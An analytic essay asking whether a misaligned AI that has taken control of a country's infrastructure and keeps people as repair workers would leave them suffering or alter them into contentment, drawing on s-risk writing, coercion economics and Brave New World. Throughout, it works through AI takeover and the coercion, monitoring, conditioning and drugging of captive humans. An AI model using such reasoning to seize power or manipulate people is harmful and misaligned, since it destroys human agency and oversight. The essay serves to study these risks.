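# Would an optimiser that needs human output make people content or leave them suffering?

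## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Suppose an AI system has taken control of a country's power stations and data centres but cannot yet build robots good enough to repair them. It keeps thousands of people alive to do the repairs, and takes account of their feelings only where these affect how well they work. It can leave them as they are, in which case many will probably be miserable, or alter them with drugs, implants or conditioning until they like the work and no longer want to leave. Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about which it would do, and about whether altering the workers would be any better for them.

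The system in this example is an optimiser, meaning any agent or process that selects whatever best serves a fixed objective. Here the term mainly refers to a misaligned AI, one whose objective differs from what its builders intended. Its treatment of the repair workers is instrumental use, meaning that it keeps them alive and working only because their output serves its objective. Unmodified suffering is suffering caused by instrumental use in people whose minds and bodies the optimiser has not altered to prevent it. Engineered contentment is satisfaction that comes from altering the person instead of the person's circumstances, such as by giving workers a drug that makes long hours and bad food agreeable rather than shortening the hours and improving the food.

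### From useful people to suffering people

Alex Towell's blog post *The Policy*, about his novel of the same name, gives a short version of a common argument. He writes that the outcome depends on whether humans are useful to the AI's objective. If they are useless to it, they die. His example is the paperclip maximiser, a stock figure in writing on AI risk, which turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies, without any malice. If humans are useful, the AI keeps them functional, and the result is an s-risk (short for "suffering risk"), which for now can be taken to mean suffering on an enormous scale. His example here is a productivity maximiser, which uses people as workers. The post is an informal source with no model or data, and it is partly meant to explain the novel's plot, but it states the inference clearly enough that we can see a gap in it.

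Towell observes that a functional person need not be a flourishing one. That is true, but a person can fail to flourish without suffering, so it doesn't follow that an AI that keeps people functional would leave them suffering. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that keeping people functional takes the AI the fewest resources when they suffer. A mechanic who dreads every shift and a mechanic whom the AI has altered to enjoy them may both keep the turbines running, and we can't infer from his observation which of the two the AI would end up with. Towell separately suggests that suffering is itself useful for teaching and controlling people, which would supply the missing premise if it were right.

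Towell's own examples include people who may not suffer at all. In one, an AI told to maximise average scores on happiness surveys might stimulate people's pleasure centres directly (known as wireheading), rewrite their memories, or train them to answer "10/10" whatever they feel. The longer version of the post, also called *The Policy*, adds an AI that maximises economic output by adjusting human biochemistry for productivity and altering people so that they need fewer resources. Towell classes all of these as s-risks. But he describes the horror of an s-risk as people continuing to exist in states they would rather not exist in, and someone in continuous artificial pleasure presumably has no such wish. His objection to these cases seems to be that "metrics are satisfied while meaning is lost", which is a serious complaint but a different one from suffering.

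The survey example also differs from the power-station example in the AI's reason for altering people. An AI that maximises happiness scores has a reason to change people built into its objective, because the scores come from their answers. An AI that needs its turbines repaired benefits from a mechanic's happiness only if it improves the repairs or reduces attempts at sabotage. That AI would also no longer need the mechanic once a machine could do the job with fewer resources, whereas the survey AI would always need people to survey.

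### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give the standard definition of a suffering risk: the danger of an outcome that contains severe suffering in astronomical quantities, far more than has occurred on Earth in its whole history. The suffering must be both severe for those who undergo it and immense in total. Towell's longer post uses a looser definition, which requires suffering that is vast in extent, intensity or duration, so a single very long ordeal might qualify.

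Suffering can be severe without being widespread enough to count as an s-risk. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man named Matt has to make copies of human minds serve as household butlers. When one copy, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up her experience of time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel points out that this is not an s-risk, but would become one if the same thing happened to an enormous population of such minds.

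Rozas (2023), *Review of the book*, a journal review of Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), gives an example of suffering that is vast in scale but not severe. In the example, humanity spreads through the universe and everyone has a wonderful life, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation lasting some minutes. Added up over enough people, the discomfort is astronomical. Rozas means this as an objection to Baumann's book, which defines s-risks by the total amount of suffering and so seems to count this happy universe as a grave s-risk. Sotala and Gloor's wording avoids the objection because it requires the suffering to be severe.

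The scale condition is more demanding than the word "enormous" suggests. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, writes that even animal farming does not meet it, since the suffering would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. It is therefore unclear whether a captive human workforce could ever be large enough, however much its members suffered. Rozas finds the threshold too restrictive and would count any possible future with substantial suffering. Sotala and Gloor also describe a "net suffering outcome", in which lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness. That test compares numbers of lives and sets no minimum, so a few thousand mechanics whose lives were mostly suffering would meet it if nobody else were left.

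DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds another qualification, describing s-risks as cases in which large numbers of future beings undergo intense *involuntary* suffering. The word "involuntary" changes little for ordinary victims, but it could matter a good deal for victims the optimiser has altered, because an optimiser able to change what people want might also change what they agree to.

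Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. An agential s-risk comes from someone who intends the harm, such as a sadistic ruler. A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent; his example is wild animals suffering on many planets. The power-station case would belong under what he calls incidental s-risks, where an efficient way of reaching some goal produces suffering as a by-product, and whoever is in charge is either indifferent to it or unwilling to sacrifice anything for an alternative. An agent unwilling to make that sacrifice might still avoid the suffering if it could do so without giving anything up. The optimiser in question has no such preference, so it would remove the suffering only if doing so served its goal.

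### Contentment, compliance and agency

Discussions of captive or altered people often run together three things that can come apart.

Contentment concerns how a life feels to the person living it. Sotala and Gloor quote an earlier essay by Gloor on "states of contentment", in which nothing bothers the person, as in meditative calm or complete absorption in a task. Such states need not be intensely pleasant. A good score on a questionnaire is weaker evidence of contentment than it seems. Sotala and Gloor mention a study in which slum-dwellers in Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives than an outsider might expect, but they caution that a person's judgement of their life and their day-to-day negative feelings are separate components of well-being. An optimiser could therefore improve people's judgements of their lives without changing how often they feel bad.

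Compliance is a person doing what the optimiser wants without resisting, however they feel about it. Agency is a person's capacity to form, revise and act on their own aims, including the aim of refusing.

Contentment, compliance and agency can each occur without the other two. Someone whose pleasure centres a machine stimulates all day is content, but she lies still and repairs nothing, so she is no use to an AI that needs mechanics, and she has lost the ability to want anything else. Greta is compliant once the confinement has broken her will, as Matt intended. She runs the house as instructed, but she is unhappy and no longer able to refuse. If she obeys only out of fear and is waiting for her chance, she has kept some agency and is a security risk to her owner. A mechanic in the power station who loathes the place and puts down her tools, knowing what the AI may do to her, is miserable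 and disobedient but still makes her own decision.

Contentment, compliance and agency can occur together, as in someone who freely chose a job, enjoys it and does it well. Contentment alone is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong. In the disputed case, people are content and compliant but have lost their agency.

The optimiser needs its mechanics to comply and to have whatever skill the repairs demand. It might get compliance by making them content, by destroying their capacity to refuse, or by doing both, or it might find that threats work with less effort. It may also need them to keep some agency. Finding faults in a complicated machine takes a person who can form a plan and drop it when it fails, and it is not obvious that a procedure could remove the ability to refuse without damaging the ability to plan this way.

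### A prediction and a judgement

"Would it be an s-risk?" contains two questions. The predictive question is what an optimiser that needed people would do to them, and the evaluative question is how to judge the result. Answering the first requires economics, brain research and the record of how owners and employers have behaved. Such evidence cannot settle the second, which depends on what makes a life go badly. Someone could be sure that the AI would make its mechanics happy and still think this the worst thing it could do to them, while someone else could regard engineered contentment as a mercy and expect that no optimiser would ever spend resources on it. When Towell moves from "useful" to "s-risk" in one step, he answers both questions without arguing separately for either answer.

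On the predictive question, one answer is that people would suffer because relieving their suffering would take resources and gain the optimiser nothing. Baumann's incidental s-risks follow this reasoning, with factory farming as the precedent. A stronger version is that the suffering would persist because it improves the work. Sotala and Gloor report a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that in a future economy of hard-working digital copies of human brains, anxious or unhappy minds might be the more productive ones.

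The opposite answer is that the optimiser would make people content because contented people are safer to keep. *Living with AGI*, a speculative online essay, imagines an AI that retains a small population of human caretakers and finds that relying on willing caretakers is more robust than forcing them, partly because willing people do not rebel. The economist Robin Hanson also expects hard-working digital minds to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor, who contrast his view with Bostrom's, reply that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being.

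Others doubt that the situation would last. In a comment on *Living with AGI*, a reader objects that keeping human caretakers looks "surprisingly inefficient" for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If so, the caretakers would be replaced, and their mood would matter to the AI only until then. DiGiovanni gives a conditional answer for digital workers. If it is very easy to design minds that suffer little or not at all, an s-risk from their labour is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some agents may have too little incentive to do it. He is writing about minds that a designer could build from scratch. Altering existing human brains, which nobody designed for the purpose, may be much harder.

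One answer to the evaluative question is that if the contentment is complete and genuine, there is no severe suffering and so, on Sotala and Gloor's definition, no s-risk. Some go further and see nothing left to regret. On the Epicurean and Buddhist view that Sotala and Gloor describe, happiness is the absence of suffering, so an untroubled captive would be happy. A more suspicious answer is that the alteration might change only what people say about their lives, or only some of their feelings, while their severe distress continues.

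Many people will feel that something would be badly wrong even if everyone were perfectly content, and existing terms can describe this without stretching the word "s-risk". *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) distinguishes s-risks from existential risks, which Bostrom defines as risks that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Either can occur without the other. An empty universe, Baumann's example, would be an existential catastrophe with no suffering. A humanity that is content but captive, and never again able to decide anything for itself, would seem to belong in the same category, even though it is full of people who would say they were happy. Rozas records a similar distinction in Baumann's book, between s-risks and dystopias, with a footnote to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions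 and drugs its members into liking their place in it. On this view, engineered contentment is a separate kind of harm. How bad it is, and whether a person should prefer it to suffering with her mind intact, are open questions.

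## Why an optimiser might leave people suffering

Two arguments could support the prediction that an optimiser would leave its mechanics miserable. The by-product argument is that the optimiser would gain nothing by relieving their misery, and it assumes only that the optimiser is indifferent to them. The other argument is that their misery is useful, so the optimiser would lose something by relieving it even if doing so took no resources. This second argument depends on claims about how people work, and economists who study forced labour have examined some of these closely.

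### Suffering that nobody pays to remove

The by-product argument is the reasoning behind Baumann's incidental s-risks. In the power station, the AI will feed its mechanics and let them sleep, because starving or tired people make mistakes. It will make them more comfortable only while the improvement in their repairs justifies the resources used. It will probably treat a mechanic's bad wrist, because she uses it to hold a spanner, but it may not treat her aching hip if she works sitting down. It won't let her visit her children unless missing them slows her work.

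Human employers make similar calculations, but pity for their workers, fear of the law or worry about losing customers usually restrains them too. An AI in full control of a country has no such worries, and by assumption it has no pity, so it would probably leave more suffering in place than a human employer facing the same trade-offs.

It is harder to say how much suffering would remain. Food, sleep, warmth and some company all help people work well, and a workforce that has them may be bored and homesick without being in agony. The argument also depends on relief bringing the optimiser no gain. If unhappy mechanics sometimes wreck a turbine, the optimiser has a reason to put some effort into making them less unhappy, though perhaps not much.

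Towell's output-maximising AI illustrates how far an optimiser could push people before their distress reduced their output. It forces people to work, abolishes leisure and creates the conditions for 23-hour working days. But nobody could work such days for long without a change to her body. A mechanic who slept for an hour a night would soon endanger herself and the machine. The example is plausible only because Towell's AI also adjusts human biochemistry, so it isn't a case of unmodified people suffering.

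### Suffering that serves a purpose

In a 2024 post, Towell asks what would happen if an AI found that "human suffering is the most efficient path to its objective". In a later post, he gives several reasons why it might be. He says suffering focuses attention, consolidates memory and speeds up learning. He says it is also effective for conditioning, since an AI can hurt people until they behave as it wants and then stop. Finally, he thinks comfortable people become independent and resist, whereas people in moderate suffering concentrate on getting relief, which makes them more predictable. He gives no evidence for these claims.

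Pain draws a person's attention mostly to itself, so a mechanic with toothache thinks about her tooth instead of her work. The claim that pain helps people learn has a little more support. Baumann observes that evolution uses pain, and takes this as a hint that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals, which mark an action as one to avoid. He has artificial learners in mind, but if the point also holds for people, it would justify short pains straight after mistakes while there was still something to learn, but not keeping an expert in distress for years.

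To condition someone, the AI must specify the behaviour it wants and check whether the person has done it. This is easy for carrying a crate across a yard and much harder for noticing that a bearing sounds wrong. A person desperate for relief may also be hard to predict, because they will take whatever relief is nearest. That could mean finishing the repair, escaping, or breaking the machine so that the shift has to end.

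Towell's word "moderate" is also important because an s-risk requires severe suffering. An AI that raised distress to its most productive level and held it there might never cause severe suffering, however many people it kept.

In some cases, an optimiser would cause suffering for its own sake, or nearly so. Towell imagines an AI that scores itself by how well it satisfies the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People in pain show a very strong preference for relief, so the AI can raise its score by hurting them and then stopping. As in his happiness survey example, though, this AI has people's reactions built into its objective and has no use for their labour.

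Baumann describes a case closer to instrumental use. Experiments on sentient creatures can produce useful knowledge while seriously harming them, and he suggests that an advanced AI might simulate large numbers of minds to learn about human psychology. Suppose the optimiser needs information from people about how ordinary humans respond to fear or loss. Making its subjects content would spoil that information. This seems to be the clearest case where an optimiser would have a reason to leave people both unaltered and suffering. For repairs, digging or any other work, suffering is useful only if it gets more out of the worker than the alternatives do.

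### Pain in place of pay

Economists usually treat the relation between employer and worker as a principal–agent problem. The principal (the employer) wants effort from the agent (the worker) but cannot observe it directly, so must reward or punish results. Employers of free workers reward good results with money. Chwe (1990) asks in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* when it would be rational to threaten pain as well.

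His answer depends on the worker's outside option, meaning what she gets by refusing or leaving. A worker with good alternatives will leave a job in which the employer hurts her, unless the pay makes up for it, but a worker with bad alternatives will put up with more. In Chwe's model, employers therefore inflict pain on people who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives, and he uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children and not adults. He also discusses the dangers of modelling such things as rational choices. That warning is fair for human history, since some masters were cruel for reasons that had nothing to do with output, but an optimiser is by definition the kind of agent that rational-choice models describe.

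In Chwe's model, the employer cannot change the worker's alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) argue in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that this leaves out the main effect of force, which is to make people accept terms they would otherwise reject. In their model, the employer can spend resources on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse, including guards, threats against families and confiscation of identity papers. A worker who refuses the employer's terms gets the value of her outside option, *u*, minus the harm the guns do to her, *g*.

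The employer sets the guns and the terms together. If the worker accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and her effort determines the probability *a* that the job succeeds. Effort costs her *c(a)*, which rises faster and faster as *a* approaches certainty. She has no money of her own, so the employer cannot fine her for failure, but he can hurt her. The best contract for him never punishes success and never rewards failure, so it comes down to a wage *w* after success and a punishment *p* after failure. The worker accepts if

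*aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *c(a)* ≥ *u* − *g*.

This is the participation constraint. The left side is her expected payoff from staying, which is the wage times the chance of earning it, minus the punishment times the chance of suffering it, minus the burden of her effort. The right side is what she gets by refusing. More guns make the right side smaller, so she will accept a worse deal.

A second condition determines how hard she works. Success is worth *w* + *p* to her, because she gains the wage and escapes the punishment. She raises her effort until the burden of a little more would equal what she could expect to gain from it. An employer who wants a given level of effort therefore has to keep *w* + *p* at a particular total, but he can choose how much of it is wage and how much is pain.

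As an invented example, suppose a mechanic succeeds 80% of the time, earns a wage of 6 when she succeeds, receives a punishment of 2 when she fails, and has an effort cost of 1.4. Her expected payoff is 4.8 − 0.4 − 1.4, or 3. If her outside option is 5 and the employer's guns reduce it by 2, refusing would also give her 3, so she is just willing to accept. If the employer adds one more unit of guns, refusing is worth only 2 to her, so he can cut the wage to 5 and raise the punishment to 3. The wage and punishment still add up to 8, so she works as hard as before. His expected wage bill falls from 4.8 to 4, and the model assumes that the extra punishment costs him nothing.

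The extra unit of guns has saved him 0.8, which equals the mechanic's chance of success. If he had wanted so little effort that she succeeded only 30% of the time, the same unit would have saved him 0.3, because he would have paid the wage less often. Guns are therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort. Guns also make each success cheaper for him, so he wants more successes. For this reason, Acemoglu and Wolitzky call coercion and effort complements.

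In the model, an employer uses more threats against people who have nowhere else to go. A worker with a poor outside option accepts a lower wage, which makes it profitable to demand more effort from her, and higher effort raises the value of guns. Since the participation constraint holds exactly, she ends up with *u* − *g*, so a worse outside option hurts her both directly and through the extra coercion it brings. The mechanics in the power station have an outside option worth close to nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coerced workers are worse off under more productive employers, who gain more from the workers' effort, and an advanced AI might well be a very productive employer.

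They also show that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker, because some welfare is lost in moving it from one to the other. This would give an optimiser no reason to avoid coercion, since it counts only its own gains and losses.

Several features of the model fit an AI less well, including the assumption that the employer sees results but not effort. Under that assumption, even a hard-working mechanic is sometimes punished for failing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could monitor effort perfectly, nobody would be punished in equilibrium, because the threat would be enough. An AI with cameras on every bench might come close to that. Its mechanics would rarely be beaten, but they would not be much better off, because the permanent threat of harm if they refused would still hold them to poor terms, at *u* − *g*.

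Punishing an agent also often costs the principal something, as Xu Lee (2019) observes in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*. An injured mechanic, for example, cannot work until she recovers. This weakens the case for pain less than it might seem to, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that their main results still hold when punishment is costly, provided that each further unit of pain costs no more to inflict than the one before. That condition could easily fail for injuries, where a little more force may turn a bruise into a lost hand. It is more likely to hold for hunger or solitary confinement, at least up to a point.

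Finally, *u* and *g* measure how the worker ranks her options, not how she feels. A payoff of *u* − *g* may be low because she is in agony, or because she has lost things she valued, such as her home and her freedom, without being in great distress from day to day. The model gives good reason to expect that captives would get a bad deal, but whether they would suffer severely depends on facts about the work and the threats that the model doesn't specify.

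### Hauling stone and repairing a turbine

So far we have assumed that the employer wants only effort. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort from care. All labour involves both, but he calls a task effort-intensive if a worker who put in slightly less effort would need much more care to keep output the same, and care-intensive if a little more care would be enough.

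Hauling stone is effort-intensive. A worker who puts in half the effort moves roughly half the stone, however carefully she places each block. An overseer can see from a distance who is pulling, and fear makes people pull harder. Repairing a turbine, by contrast, is care-intensive. A mechanic who rushes may leave a blade slightly out of line, and nobody may notice until vibration wrecks the machine a month later. Fear makes her rush and gives her a reason to hide a mistake she ought to report.

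Fenoaltea's model compares the costs and benefits of supervision and pain with those of ordinary rewards, and implies that pain suits effort-intensive work while rewards suit care-intensive work. The reason is partly psychological. Drawing on research on anxiety and arousal, he notes, for instance, that anger makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones. Another reason is the damage a resentful worker can do. He estimates that in the American South, the equipment, animals, buildings and other property that a careless or malicious slave could ruin were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. The figure was proportionally much higher on a Roman vineyard, where a few bad cuts could destroy years of growth. It would be higher still in a power station or a data centre, where one mechanic may work on a machine worth more than everything on a plantation.

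The historical pattern he reports fits the theory reasonably well. At the silver mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. American ironworks that used slaves seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, unlike the mines. *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts* (Rihll, 2021) describes something similar in the Greco-Roman world, where slaves in manufacturing and services did skilled or careful work and were motivated by the prospect of freedom. An AI that controls everything would find it difficult to copy that arrangement, because any worker it promised to release would still live under its rule.

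Fenoaltea also suggests why an owner might not be able to switch between the two methods. He argues that owners of established Roman estates could profit from hiring gangs for the heavy digging, because if they drove their own slaves with pain, they would lose the goodwill they needed for tending the vines. Similarly, a mechanic whom the AI beats to make her move crates is unlikely to take much care when she later works on its bearings.

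Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern by incentives rather than nerves or resentment. In their model, a worker who becomes more productive for her current employer attracts more coercion, so she does better by not becoming more productive. A threatened mechanic has good reason to stay mediocre at repairing this turbine, and even to sabotage it. But a coercive employer has more reason than an employer of free workers to invest in whatever raises her productivity in this job without improving her alternatives. The AI could therefore train her itself, though this would not be easy because she gains by failing to learn.

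It therefore matters what an advanced AI would still lack. It is unlikely to need human strength for long, because engines and cranes already supply strength far more cheaply than human muscle. The AI in the power station keeps people because its robots are not good enough at repairs, which suggests that it lacks dexterity and the ability to handle awkward, unfamiliar situations on the spot. It might also need judgements or approvals that only a human can give. All of this work is care-intensive, and if Fenoaltea is right, pain is a poor way to get it. As an AI becomes able to do more for itself, more of the remaining human work will probably be of this kind.

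A serious objection to this is that an AI may understand the turbine better than any mechanic and need only her hands. It could talk her through the repair step by step over an earpiece and check her work by camera. The AI would then supply most of the care, and her job would be much more like hauling stone, where workers do as they are told, quickly, because they suffer if they don't. Close monitoring would also let the AI catch carelessness as it happened, which no vineyard overseer could do. An AI that seized power before it had many machines might also need large numbers of people just to dig trenches and lay cable.

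The reply works only as far as the skill can be put into instructions. A good mechanic knows how a thread feels just before it strips, but she may not be able to describe the feeling, and the AI may not be able to dictate it. Monitoring also doesn't stop her hands from shaking. So pain seems likely to be useful for cruder jobs and jobs the AI can break into simple steps, and to harm the work where the AI must rely on a person's own attention. Machines would also take over much of the cruder work first.

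### Pain compared with altering the worker

The comparison so far has been between pain and pay, but an optimiser able to alter people could also change what they like and dislike. The economics of coercion doesn't cover this possibility. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's participation constraint, the employer can choose *w*, *p* and *g*, but the worker's cost of effort, *c(a)*, and the value she places on leaving are fixed. Chwe and Fenoaltea also treat the worker's preferences as fixed. This was a sensible simplification for plantations and mills, whose owners had no drug or implant that would make people enjoy the work, but it is much less sensible for an AI that might have one.

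Under the same constraint, suppose a drug makes the mechanic's work one unit less unpleasant at every level of effort. The employer could then cut her wage by as much as one more unit of guns would let him. If the drug also made extra effort less unpleasant, he could maintain a smaller gap between what she gets for success and for failure, by offering a smaller wage, threatening a smaller punishment, or both. If she came to like the work enough, he might need neither. Altering her is therefore a substitute for threatening her, and his choice depends on what each costs and on how the alteration affects her skill. A proof that guns are worth buying when the only alternative is a higher wage doesn't settle that choice. Only models in which employers can also spend money on changing what their workers want address it directly, and other economists have built such models.

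The by-product argument has a related weakness. It is most convincing when relief means shorter hours, better food and more doctors, which use up resources every day. A single operation that left the mechanic untroubled by long hours might use far fewer resources over her working life. The optimiser would still have no reason to perform it if her contentment brought no benefit, since even a simple operation uses some resources. But a small benefit, such as slightly fewer broken turbines, would be enough to make the operation worthwhile.

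However, an optimiser could alter people without making them content. Towell's 23-hour workers need altered biochemistry to stay awake and alert, but the optimiser would need a separate reason to stop them from hating the work. Without one, it might leave them suffering even if it could change their bodies to relieve them.

An AI can also use pain to change what people want. If it hurts a mechanic whenever she resists, she may at first obey only to avoid the pain, as the economic models assume. After enough of this she may stop wanting to resist, and the AI will then have changed the preferences that those models hold fixed. Greta, the copied mind in *Black Mirror*, went through something like this in solitary confinement, and her owner did not need to keep punishing her once she had given in. Towell's point about conditioning may therefore be right about how an optimiser would begin without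 showing that the suffering would last.

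## Why an optimiser might make people content

Even a small benefit could make it worthwhile for an optimiser to change its workers so that they are content. People who expect it to do this think the benefit would be large, because miserable workers cause large losses for whoever depends on them, and a single change to the worker might prevent most of those losses.

### What misery costs

The most obvious drawback of leaving people suffering is that they may openly resist. A miserable mechanic may refuse orders, try to escape, or help others cut off the AI's power supply. Even if the AI wins every time, repairs stop during the conflict, and it may kill or injure people whose work it needs.

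Sabotage is safer for her, because the AI may never find out who did it, and even rare sabotage can do a lot of damage. As an invented example, suppose each unhappy mechanic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking a turbine in any year, and replacing the turbine takes as many resources as keeping 300 mechanics for a year. The expected loss from sabotage then adds 30% to the resources needed to keep each unhappy mechanic.

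Years of distress also make people ill, and if a mechanic kills herself, the AI loses her training. A threat to kill her also stops working once the terms of her work are so bad that she would rather be dead. The AI could still threaten her children, but it would also have to prevent her from killing herself.

Supervision adds to all this, and it works badly when the supervisor can't judge the work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes this point about the reverse situation, in which humans depend on AI systems for research they cannot closely check. It compares the AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer as long as obedience looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or there is food elsewhere, hunger makes the dog less helpful. Similarly, a mechanic who badly wants to go home has a motive to cheat when the AI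 can't tell a good repair from a bad one. But a well-fed dog still needs a reason to help, and relieving the mechanic's misery would remove a distraction and her motive to cheat without making her care about the turbine.

The AI could deal with each of these problems separately, using guards to prevent escape and doctors to treat illness, but solving one can make another worse. Harsher threats may stop open refusal while driving more people to despair. Taking away a mechanic's sharp tools keeps her from harming herself or the machine, but it also leaves her unable to do much repair work. If the AI could keep her from being miserable, she would have less reason to refuse work, damage anything or want to die. She would probably also be healthier, and the AI could watch her less. This is the strongest argument for expecting contentment, and it doesn't require the AI to be kind.

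### Willing caretakers

*Living with AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 under the name A. Nobody, applies this reasoning to people whom an AI keeps for emergencies. The essay's AI is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly one that can do any intellectual task a human can. It keeps a small human population to restart its electronics if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disables them, since either would leave human minds relatively unaffected.

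This job makes willingness especially valuable. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the harm *g* that the AI can do to someone who refuses falls to zero when the AI is switched off, which is when it needs the repair. A caretaker who had worked only out of fear could then refuse. The writer A. Nobody expects the AI to prevent this by making itself the caretakers' only source of comfort and security, so that they would repair it to protect their way of life.

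The author thinks the AI would do better not to alter the caretakers' genes or brains. Intelligence, creativity and adaptability depend on the whole mind working together, so a change meant to produce obedience might also destroy the ability to improvise. Comfort and conditioning look safer. After a few generations, people who had never heard of another way of living would not think of rebelling, and they would police one another.

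The plan has weaknesses, some of which A. Nobody points out. A disaster that cut the AI off from the caretakers might also lead them to think for themselves, so their conditioning could fail in the very emergency the AI keeps them for. Strictly limiting their numbers would mean controlling who has children, which people tend to resent deeply. The AI might reward good service with permission to have a child, but those it turned down could become bitter. A. Nobody then reconsiders biological changes, suggesting drugs or genetic modification to weaken the desire for children, despite having called such changes unpredictable.

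The caretakers would be happy but would also feel a good deal of fear. The author expects them to cling to their comforts because the AI has made them acutely aware of how much worse life could be. People can be content while fearing a loss that never comes, but people the AI deliberately keeps afraid would be less content than the essay's comparison with the Garden of Eden suggests.

A more basic difficulty, raised by a reader, is that the caretakers may rebel if the AI suppresses their independence too little, but will lose the flexible thinking it keeps them for if it suppresses too much. A. Nobody largely accepts this, and had already written that caretakers with too little autonomy would be useless.

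The author doesn't believe the premise either. They argued in earlier essays that an AGI would probably wipe humanity out, and they concede in this one that an AGI wouldn't truly need people. They end the essay by agreeing with any reader who finds it "a little weak". The essay states the reasoning clearly, but it isn't useful as evidence because it has no figures on how much misery reduces output or how well conditioning works.

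### *Brave New World*

The fullest early statement of the argument is a novel, *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932), which describes a World State six centuries in the future that grows human embryos in bottles and divides them into five castes. Alphas do work that requires judgement, and Epsilons do the simplest labour. The State fits each caste to its work before birth. Technicians starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen to keep their intelligence low. They expose future tropical miners and steelworkers to alternating heat and cold, and pair the cold with uncomfortable X-rays so that these people are born with a horror of cold. Teachers later train them to love the heat.

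One example in *Brave New World* resembles the power station. Engineers who repair the outside of rockets in flight have to work upside down. While they are embryos, technicians halve their supply of artificial blood when they are upright and double it when they are upside down, so they grow up truly happy only when standing on their heads. The director of the hatchery explains that all conditioning aims to make people like a destiny they can't escape.

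In Huxley's novel, conditioning alone doesn't keep people content, so they take soma, a drug that calms anger and gives them what the Controller, Mustapha Mond, calls a holiday from the facts. Everyone must also have a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenaline, as a substitute for the fear and rage that their lives no longer provide.

A visitor asks Mond why the State doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that an Alpha made to do Epsilon work would go mad or start smashing things, and cites an experiment as proof. The Controllers cleared Cyprus and gave it to 22,000 Alphas, along with farms and factories. The Alphas neglected the land, went on strike, and schemed to get or keep the better jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 of them, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a stable society must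 breed most of its workers for lowly jobs, and insists that these workers are happier than their superiors.

Huxley invented the experiment, so it can't show that real people would behave like this. It does illustrate the argument that an optimiser would lose by making people miserable, because Mond values the lower castes' happiness partly as protection against having his throat cut. But the World State is a poor model of an optimiser that wants output. Its Inventions Office holds thousands of labour-saving plans, and Mond refuses to use them because too much leisure makes people restless and every change threatens stability. He keeps a third of the population on the land although factories could make all the food. An AI that only wanted its turbines repaired would adopt all those inventions and then have no use for the workers.

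In a 1946 foreword, Huxley made the argument without relying on the plot. Government by clubs, firing squads and artificial famine is inefficient, he wrote, and a really efficient dictatorship would rule slaves who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". In *Aldous to George*, a 1949 letter to George Orwell, he predicted that rulers would discover this within a generation and turn to infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs. In *The Ultimate Revolution*, a later speech at Berkeley, he again predicted that in about a generation a drug would create "a kind of painless concentration camp". No government is known to rule mainly by such means today. The drugs may not be good enough yet, but the delay is a reason not to take it for granted that keeping people content is efficient.

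### Upbringing, drugs, rewiring and reward

An optimiser might first look for people who would be content without being altered. The foreword lists a science of human differences among the inventions a dictator would need, so that managers could give each person a suitable job. A mechanic who already loves turbines doesn't need to be made to love them, so her contentment isn't engineered. But she may still hate captivity, and there may be too few people like her.

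For everyone else, the optimiser could use environment and upbringing, drugs, motive rewiring, or direct stimulation of reward. Motive rewiring means changing what a person wants without changing her knowledge or skill. The table gives rough judgements about how each method would work on biological people.

| Means | Cost | Reversibility | Precision | Agency left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and upbringing | High and slow at first, then moderate | Low once a person is grown | Low; shapes a whole outlook | Can plan and improvise, but may never think of leaving |
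| Drugs | Low per dose, but continuing | High in the short term | Low; most act on much of the brain | Depends on the dose; may return between doses |
| Rewiring of motives | Very high to develop, perhaps low per person after that | Probably low | Has to be very high | Can plan and choose, but no longer wants to refuse |
| Direct stimulation of reward | An operation, then little | The current stops at once; the implant stays | High for pleasure, low for its object | Little if constant, more if occasional |

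Raising people to be content takes too long for an AI that needs repairs this year. In *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community, the founder boasts that the children are seldom envious, but remarks that one member was already twelve when the community began, which was a little late to undo her earlier training. A captured mechanic of forty would presumably be much harder to retrain. An AI that expected to need people for a century could wait for their children to grow up, but it would also have to keep them comfortable, since Huxley thought nobody could come to love servitude without economic security.

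Drugs work on the adults the AI already has, and it can lower the dose if repairs suffer. But drugs wear off. If a disaster interrupted the supply, the AI would have angry mechanics, perhaps in withdrawal, just when it needed them most. A drug that quiets a mechanic's resentment of the AI may also quiet her worry about a strange noise in a bearing, since both are states of unease.

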